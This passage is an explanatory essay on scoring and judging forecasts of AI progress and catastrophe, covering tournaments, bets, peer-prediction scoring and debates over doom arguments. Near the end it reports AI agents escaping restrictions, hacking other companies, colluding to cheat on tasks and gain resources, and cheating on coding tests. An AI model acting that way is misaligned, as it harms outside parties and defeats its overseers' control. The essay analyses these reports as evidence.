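| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
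| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four results aren't independent, because general progress in language models contributed to all of them. Multiplying their ratios together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the real evidence is much weaker, perhaps closer to what one or two of the ratios would give.

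On climate technology, however, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when experts had predicted 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts in each field may have been more optimistic about the technology they knew best, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

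Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, much as a rule that always predicts growth looks good in most years. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

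For AI risk, the most important finding is that participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The best short-term forecasters disagreed about the risk of extinction, so a client could not settle that argument by following them.

This does not show that near-term skill is useless for long-run forecasting, since nobody yet knows which long-run forecasts were right. Skilled forecasters could disagree about extinction and still be closer to the truth on average than unskilled ones. The score may also be a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI, because it combines questions about AI with others about hydrogen prices and bioweapons. With 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 would normally be statistically significant, so the tournament could have detected a moderately strong relationship. But luck on 38 questions obscures the difference between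 good and bad forecasters, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

Another reason to expect a weak correlation is that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. When worried and sceptical people give similar answers, the results can't favour either side, however many questions resolve. The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and includes one with a clearer split. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists by then, and superforecasters gave 1%.

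### From forecasting AI to forecasting politics

Whether capable AI leads to catastrophe also depends on what governments, companies and voters do about it. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who have forecast AI's abilities well have done worse on politics and culture. They forecast abilities by taking steadily rising graphs seriously, and there is no such graph for how the American president will see AI or whether China will negotiate.

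Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo published in 2021. It correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, followed by AI agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But it also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, which turned out smaller than Kokotajlo had feared, and an internet split into separate ideological zones, which did not appear. Kokotajlo has said he was "probably just wrong" that AI persuasion would shift people's political views. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake in predicting that China would centralise its AI companies.

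The pattern is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from one forecaster, and Nardo sorted the predictions after the results were known. One correct prediction on the mostly technical list, that chatbots would talk about their feelings and companies would shape what they say, is at least partly about culture. A wide range of dates can be the more honest forecast, though Nardo complains that it made *AI 2027* less precise than the earlier story.

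If Nardo is right, a forecaster with an excellent record on benchmarks should get little extra credit for views on how governments will respond to a dangerous AI. Forecasters should therefore be asked political questions too. Someone who expects governments to do nothing could give one probability that the United States will require approval for new frontier models by the end of 2028, and another for a treaty with China. Such questions would test forecasts about a part of the route to catastrophe that benchmark scores leave out, though not forecasts of what a superintelligent AI would do.

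### Ledgers and contests that distort the record

The value of near-term scoring depends on which forecasts are scored. The AI Forecast Ledger grades "the loudest public predictions about AI", and it marked four of its five settled claims as missed. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 90 cautious predictions at 90% and ten bold ones at 20% will be right 83 times out of 100 on average. A ledger that scored only the bold ones would show an average of two hits in ten, the same success rate as in the AI Forecast Ledger, and make the forecaster look incompetent.

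A forecast's grade also depends on the criterion the grader chooses. The ledger lists Hinton's claim about radiologists as a miss because the number of radiologists in America rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is good evidence against his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't measure whether AI reads scans better than they do, which was the reason he gave.

The ledger's one hit came from Yudkowsky's bet against Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Bets are a good source of claims because both sides agree on the terms beforehand and one of them has to lose. But the ledger has no entry for Christiano's side, even though knowing that he once bet against faster progress would help readers judge his current warning.

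The people keeping a fairer ledger would choose claims by a rule set in advance, such as taking every dated prediction about AI in certain publications, including predictions that something will not happen. Before each deadline, they would publish the criterion for grading the claim and the evidence that would change the grade. They would also ask forecasters for probabilities, because getting one in five right is a bad result for claims made at 90% but exactly what should happen for claims made at 20%.

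Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed that forecasters who compete to outscore one another have a reason to exaggerate, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose 20 people enter a contest with four independent questions, everyone believes each event is 60% likely, and the best average Brier score wins a single prize. If all 20 are honest, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of the prize. If one person instead announces 100% on every question, that person wins outright if all four events happen, which has a chance of 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%. Exaggerating therefore improves that person's chance of winning, even though it worsens their expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40.

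More questions help, because a run of lucky guesses becomes less likely. Someone who announced 100% on a hundred such questions would almost never win, though a smaller exaggeration might still pay. If the organisers want a single winner, they can hold a lottery in which each entrant's chance of winning is

(1 + the others' average Brier score − the entrant's own Brier score) / 20.

These chances always add up to 100%, and each entrant maximises their own chance by being honest. The exaggerator's expected chance falls to (1 + 0.24 − 0.40) / 20 = 4.2%, below the 5% they would get by being honest. The drawback is that luck decides most of the result. Even someone who knew all four answers would win only about 6% of the time. Organisers who don't need a winner can avoid this by paying all the entrants according to their own scores.

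## The case for scoring forecasts that may never resolve

AI forecasters disagree most about whether very capable AI would lead to catastrophe, and near-term questions can't test that. Economists and psychologists have tried to judge such forecasts without waiting for the outcome, using bets in which one side pays in advance and scores that compare a forecast with other people's answers. Anyone can also check whether a forecast is consistent with the forecaster's other estimates.

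### Why ordinary scoring fails for extinction

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty because someone eventually compares the forecast with the outcome. After human extinction, nobody will be left to pay or admire the forecaster who was right. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check. It compares this problem to a manager asking an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays the adviser only at the end of the quarter, the adviser's best answer is zero, whatever the real risk.

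The Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same result. If p is the probability of extinction and q is the probability the forecaster announces, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Nobody will record a score after extinction, so the first term drops out, and the second is smallest when q is zero. Forecasters judged only in crisis years have the opposite incentive, because they score best by announcing 100%.

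Leaving some forecasts unscored is harmless if the choice of which to score doesn't depend on the outcome. As Lehmann notes, an organiser can ask about ten scientific findings and pay for accuracy on only the one that somebody later retests, and forecasters still do best by answering honestly on all ten. Extinction forecasts don't meet this condition, because the outcome determines whether they are scored.

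### Bets that pay the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought Eliezer Yudkowsky's fears about AI were fanciful, paid him $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. If either man dies, his heirs take over the bet.

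Paying Yudkowsky in advance solves the problem of collecting, since he can spend the $100 before any catastrophe. The terms also seem to imply a probability. He repays $200 only if the world survives, so he would appear to break even at a 50% chance of doom.

This reading leaves out 13 years of interest. Money that earns 5.5% a year after inflation doubles in that time, and Caplan called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". If the world survives, the bet pays more than savings would at any real rate below 5.5%. If it ends, both will be worthless to him. His choice between betting and saving therefore doesn't depend on how likely he thinks doom is, provided Yudkowsky can be relied on to pay.

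The same is true for a pessimist with savings or access to credit. The table compares three ways to get an extra $100 to spend in 2017, using illustrative interest rates, adjusted for inflation.

| Source of the $100 | Cost in 2030 if the world survives | Cost if it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Savings that would have earned 2% | $129 | Nothing |
| A loan at 3% | $147 | Nothing |
| The bet | $200 | Nothing |

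Even someone certain of doom should use savings and cheap loans before taking the bet, so refusing it is not a sign of insincerity. A pessimist may accept it only because they have no cheaper source of money, want publicity, or value money today more than twice as much as money in 2030.

All three reasons seem to apply to Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Grilo gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI. Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. These terms are equivalent to a loan at about 21% a year. Colbourn said in the comments that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, and that his main motive was to signal how seriously he took the danger. He also thought that money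 for PauseAI now was worth far more than twice the amount in 2028, because it might help prevent the catastrophe.

Grilo's side of the bet reveals just as little. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, but calculated that the bet was worthwhile if at least 60% of the payment arrived, so someone far more worried about AI could have accepted the same terms.

The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay. One commenter pointed out that a person who expects the world to end has little reason to keep enough money to do so. The borrower could offer a house or other asset as security, but a borrower who sets aside the full repayment can't spend it before the catastrophe, which removes the benefit of being paid early.

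In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. If it does, Caplan will double his money in less than four years, a return of more than 19% a year. He adds that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to do this. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom and cares mostly about their own spending. But someone who gives doom a 20% chance expects that they will probably survive and have to repay the debt. Someone who hopes to prevent the catastrophe also has reasons to stay solvent.

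Prepaid bets are even less useful for small probabilities. Ignoring interest, a fair repayment on $100 would be $101.01 for someone who gives doom a 1% chance and $100.10 for someone who gives it a 0.1% chance. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in the interest rate over 13 years would change the repayment more than this tenfold disagreement does.

### Predicting other forecasters

An organiser can instead score forecasters against one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed recruiting forecasters with strong records and splitting them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more for being closer. Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question carefully should do the same and report what they find.

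This depends on what the forecasters expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine asking three people how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They might answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If the prize is only for agreement, three people who all say zero earn as much as three who all say 500 million. To rule out agreement on a lazy answer, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that people who research the question properly expect to reach the same answer. The prize must also be worth the effort.

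Forecasters have a reason to ignore anything they think the other team has missed, such as an untranslated article. Large teams that share information reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that resolved within a month, including questions about temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups and compared them with 17 superforecasters. The table shows median errors relative to the control group's average, so lower is better.

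| Group | Reward | Error of central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Prizes drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | Prizes for matching the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | Prizes for matching the outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the first measure and slightly but significantly worse on the second. Both scoring methods did better than no incentive.

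Lehmann points out that the experiment, unlike the proposed method, had participants predict superforecasters' answers rather than one another's, and that they may have assumed the superforecasters were close to the truth. That was a sensible assumption on short-term questions, but no panel has a comparable record on extinction, so participants would have much less reason to treat a panel's answers as a substitute for the truth.

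In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But in August 2020 their combined median forecast for deaths that year, assuming no sudden change in policy, was 280,000, while the actual number was about 379,000. A forecaster who privately expected 379,000 would have earned less by saying so. In a later survey, 7 of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though usually not by much.

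### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A person's score is

ln(x / y) + Σ x ln(z / x).

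In the first term, x is the share of people who chose the same answer as this person, and y is the geometric average of the shares everyone predicted for that answer. The second term adds up x ln(z / x) over all the possible answers, where x is the share of people who chose each answer and z is the share this person predicted for it. Its maximum is zero, reached when those predictions are exactly right.

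Suppose we ask a large group of researchers whether AI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The 30% who say yes predict that 40% of the group will say yes, while the 70% who say no predict that only 15% will.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | First term | Second term | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
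| No | 70% | 77% | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.16 |

"Yes" scores better because it was more common than people predicted, even though most people said no. This scoring rewards honest answers because people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will usually expect "yes" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so expects it to score well.

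The argument requires a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and expect everyone else to be honest. Those who hold the same opinion must also draw the same conclusions about others. Lehmann notes that real respondents often start with very different beliefs, and that people could earn as much by coordinating on dishonest answers.

Most experiments have not tested the formula itself. Researchers usually told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how. In one study that Lehmann describes, people who had to give up the money donated 44% of their earnings. People given a hypothetical choice said they would donate 77%, but those who also believed the system rewarded honesty said 47%. Telling people that honesty would earn them more clearly reduced exaggeration, but it might have worked just as well with no formula behind it. Even complete honesty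 would not settle the argument about AI, since forecasters can sincerely believe very different things.

### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays traders when an event happens or fails to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays them according to its own final forecast. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and announce a probability. After each announcement, the market has a small chance of closing. The last few participants receive a flat fee. The market pays everyone else for how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, using the formula

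r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)],

where p is the previous forecast, q is the participant's own and r is the final one. Someone who raises the forecast from 5% to 10% earns 0.036 if it ends at 12%, and loses 0.017 if it ends at 5%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a market in which everyone copies the first participant pays nobody.

The final forecast can be used in place of the truth because the last participant has seen everyone else's forecasts. Participants might still exaggerate to mislead those who come after them, but this becomes less profitable when enough later participants have their own information.

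Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that participants are perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, and that they share the same starting beliefs. Each participant must have some private information but not overwhelming evidence. Different information must lead to different forecasts, and each person's information must be independent of the others' once the truth is fixed.

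These conditions fit AI risk badly. Forecasters mostly read the same papers, so their information isn't independent. The worried and sceptical groups in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* stayed far apart after eight weeks of argument, which would be very unlikely if they had shared starting beliefs and responded rationally to each other. Theorists make nearly the same assumptions about ordinary prediction markets, but those markets eventually have an outcome to correct them. Srinivasan and colleagues say testing their design on real people is the most important next step.

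### When everyone is wrong together

The main objection to these methods is that forecasters who all make the same error can still score well. The model behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average. If everyone's information is biased in the same direction, the teams will agree on a biased forecast and score as well as if they had been right.

Reciprocal scoring can penalize forecasters who are right when their peers are wrong. When the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, reciprocal scoring would have given one of the worst scores to someone who correctly said 2026. Forecasters who worry about their reputation already have a reason to stay close to their peers' forecasts, and reciprocal scoring would add a cash reward for doing so.

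The defence is that agreement between forecasters can still be useful evidence when they have good records and work independently. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends using predictions of other people's judgments only to supplement scores based on outcomes. Rewarding people according to others' answers may also encourage them to work harder. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people could do extra unpaid tasks to gather evidence before making a prediction. Those rewarded according to other people's answers did more of these tasks than those with no reward for accuracy, but fewer than those paid according to the truth. In another experiment, scoring people against a combined forecast improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as using the Brier score did.

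But people can also learn to exploit such systems. When online workers repeatedly played a simple game that rewarded them according to each other's reports, they soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more. Workers who received a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these methods for science, policy or business.

### Two uses on AI

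In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources, including AI. If skill at predicting other people's forecasts is a sign of good judgment, this is evidence for the lower estimates.

A less flattering explanation is that someone with typical views can predict the group well just by assuming that others think alike. Probabilities can't go below zero, so when the median is close to 1%, the people furthest from it are those with high estimates. A participant at 25% who assumed that others roughly agreed would do much worse than one at 0.1% who made the same assumption. Predicting other participants may also be a different skill from predicting events, since participants' accuracy on short-term questions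 was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. The institute was still testing whether skill at predicting other participants is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts.

LEAP let its panelists' later answers settle a question that would otherwise be hard to judge. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of its panelists would then choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

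An expected share of votes is not a probability. Two panelists could both answer 23% while holding completely different views:

| Panelist's belief | Expected share choosing "rapid" | Chance that a majority chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist chooses "rapid"; otherwise nobody will | 23% | 23% |
| Progress will certainly be ambiguous, and 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" | 23% | 0% |

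One of the report's authors told critics that the panel's later verdict was meant to stand in for the truth, as the other team's median does in reciprocal scoring. In December 2025 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but readers still can't learn from it how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. LEAP could have found out by asking experts for the probability that most panelists would choose "rapid".

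### Checking a forecast against itself

Some errors in a forecast can be found without knowing the outcome or anyone else's opinion. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive by 2030, and a 20% chance that, if it does, it will cause a catastrophe by 2035. Together, these forecasts imply a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance of both events. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 must be at least that high, since one could also happen without advanced AI arriving by 2030. If the same forecaster puts the overall chance at 3%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. To keep the 3%, the forecaster would have to lower the 50% to 15% or less, the 20% to 6% or less, or both by smaller amounts.

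The inconsistency guarantees a worse score than necessary. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that both events will happen and a 3% chance that a catastrophe will happen by any route. The table compares the total Brier score for these two forecasts with the total if the forecaster had given 6.5% for each.

| What happens by 2035 | Total score for 10% and 3% | Total score for 6.5% and 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
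| No catastrophe | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Catastrophe after advanced AI arrives by 2030 | 1.751 | 1.748 |
| Catastrophe without advanced AI by 2030 | 0.951 | 0.878 |

The consistent pair scores better in every case, so we can tell before 2035 that the original forecasts need changing. This does not mean that 6.5% is right, or that the forecaster should split the difference.

Other checks are even simpler. The chance of extinction can't be higher than the chance of a catastrophe that includes extinction, and the chance of an event by 2050 can't be lower than its chance by 2035. A forecaster should also give the same answer however someone phrases the question. In surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of rare events such as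 lightning strikes. One of the institute's employees expected the phrasing to affect experts and superforecasters less, since they had thought more about the subject or were more used to probabilities.

Changes in a forecast over time allow a further check. In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for whether people revise their probabilities too much. It compares two quantities:

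movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²

reduction in uncertainty = p₀(1 − p₀) − pₙ(1 − pₙ)

Here p₀ is the first forecast and pₙ is the latest. If forecasters start with well-calibrated beliefs and respond correctly to evidence, the two quantities are equal on average. For example, suppose someone starts at 10% and then learns the answer. They will move to 100% one time in ten and to 0% the other nine times. The average movement is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9. The average is the same if they learn the answer gradually.

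A forecaster might move the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2035 from 10% to 40%, back to 10%, up to 40% again and back to 10%. Each change adds 0.3² = 0.09, so the total movement is 0.36. That is four times the average for someone who goes from 10% to knowing the answer, yet the reduction in uncertainty is zero because the forecast ended where it began. This suggests the forecaster overreacts to news.

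One series of forecasts is weak evidence, however, because the two quantities need to match only on average. A forecaster who responds correctly to evidence has at most a 25% chance of rising from 10% to 40%, since otherwise the original 10% would have been too low. From 40%, the chance of falling back to 10% is at most two thirds. A single rise and fall can happen about one time in six, and two in a row about one time in 36. Among 100 forecasters who revise correctly, two or three might have a record like this one. The test is much more informative across many forecasters, or across many separate questions from the same person.

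It also requires probabilities for a fixed event, so it can't be applied to the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland revised in both directions. They would have to publish a probability for the same deadline with each update, and even then one change of direction would prove little.

A forecaster who never changes a number passes the test, because both movement and uncertainty reduction are zero. A stubborn forecaster can look the same as one with good judgment until the evidence changes enough to require a revision.

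A forecaster can also pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. Two forecasters might both give advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and consider it the only possible cause of an AI catastrophe by 2035. If one puts the chance of catastrophe after it arrives at 20% and the other at 0.2%, their overall forecasts are 10% and 0.1%. Both forecasters are consistent, but their overall forecasts differ by a factor of 100.

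## The case against relying on probabilities of a one-off AI catastrophe

If two consistent forecasts can differ by a factor of 100 and nobody can tell which is closer to the truth, a government might do better to ignore both. Officials often hear high figures. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two AI safety researchers. Buck Shlegeris sees a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, AI with goals its makers did not intend will leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic sees a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade.

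### Where a probability could come from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on probabilities of an AI catastrophe. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events and don't object to such forecasts as research. But they say a government that restricts people's freedom has to explain why, so it needs to know what a probability is based on. They consider three possible bases: similar past events, a tested theory, and the forecaster's own judgment.

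Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by about 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock noted that forecasters could compare a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

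A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and know how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address whether people could control such an AI.

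That leaves judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ enormously. These are the estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor say the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. One idea was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, accidentally wiping out humanity.

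### Whether a good record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough to justify a probability the forecaster can't explain. They give the example of someone who is excellent at calling elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it, because skill at forecasting elections is little evidence that someone can predict an alien landing.

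They also argue that a judge can't tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, but G never announces less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F would outscore G under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

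These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If every question concerned such an event, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, when the true chance of each is one in a million, will almost certainly see none of them happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%.

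A forecaster's track record can reveal exaggeration about rare dangers when there are hundreds of cases to check, such as individual banks or dams that might fail. An AI takeover doesn't offer that many cases, so the alien example is the stronger argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The log score heavily penalizes near-zero forecasts that turn out wrong, which may push estimates up further. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. Under a proper scoring rule, they get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%, which is 100 times the risk they consider most likely. But the average is not really inflated,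 because a one-in-five chance of a 5% risk is a 1% risk, and someone deciding whether to buy protection should use that figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the danger. They set these aside because the people who want restrictions cite the high probabilities and so have the burden of proof. A reader objected in the comments that the uncertainty applies to their own position too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. That objection seems right. Their argument weakens the case for restrictions based on a 10% estimate, but it does not support an estimate near zero.

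*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities help hold people to account by showing who has been consistently accurate about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful if the questions are meaningful. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The two agreed with that number, but only because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams.

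### Their position in 2026

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being anything like a new species. Narayanan (2026) later added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the comparison holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

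They now want to look for that discontinuity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They announced a non-profit that will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers AI agents produced.

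The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 don't contradict this result. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers, and a computer can check a proof. But models change so quickly that one round of rejected papers is weak evidence about the next generation, and the planned repeats will be more informative.

They want a wide range of defences and consider society's resilience the most neglected of them. This fits the 2024 argument. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is useful whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%, so the government doesn't need to decide which estimate is right.

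### The charge that no evidence could refute doom

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that AI trained by current methods will develop strange goals of its own and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone in pursuing them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that this theory makes no testable predictions about the AI that exists before the catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the argument, since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their essay begins by noting that critics accuse them of destroying the world.

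Yudkowsky and Soares did offer some evidence in their online supplement, which lists six kinds of AI misbehaviour, including cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, not alien ones, and that they are rare. They also object that the book dismisses good behaviour because companies trained the AI to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

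The complaint has a basis in probability theory. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, but would raise it to 50% if tests caught an AI plotting against its makers, which they think is 40% likely. If the tests catch nothing, their estimate must fall to about 17%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average 30%. Anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence of a coming catastrophe must therefore count its absence as evidence against one, though perhaps only weak evidence. By the same rule, Barnett and colleagues, who treat everyday good behaviour as a reason for confidence, should become less confident if they see serious misbehaviour.

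### Predicting the end but not the path

*Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, distinguishes "hard calls" from "easy calls". Yudkowsky has argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. A beginner can't predict a chess engine's moves but can predict that it will win.

We can predict that a chess engine will beat a person without predicting its moves, because people have watched engines win thousands of games. Nobody has seen a superintelligent AI, so people still dispute whether it would defeat humans, or even oppose them. Theories that predict an outcome also usually predict something observable before it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it next month.

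A better reply is that current AI can't provide the relevant test. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a paragraph-by-paragraph response by forum user S.K., points out that no known AI could survive without people or take over the world. An AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what a stronger one would do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in the book that engineers can test their methods only before AI is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work afterwards, on the first try.

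Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line will be so sharp. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can see problems and fix them. This part of the disagreement can be tested, and there is some evidence from 2026. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their restrictions in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. They add that groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources.

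Both sides can cite these events. The agents did not do lasting damage on the scale the book describes, and OpenAI had the chance to learn from the failure, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But OpenAI disclosed the events only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that they had been worse than it first implied. People can't fix problems they don't know about, so the events weaken the assumption that a middle stage would be safe.

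Whether a theory is testable also depends on which rival it is compared with. People who expected powerful AI within decades made a prediction that could have failed, and it did better than the view that such AI was impossible. But near-term events can't refute either pessimists or people who expect equally powerful AI to remain safe.

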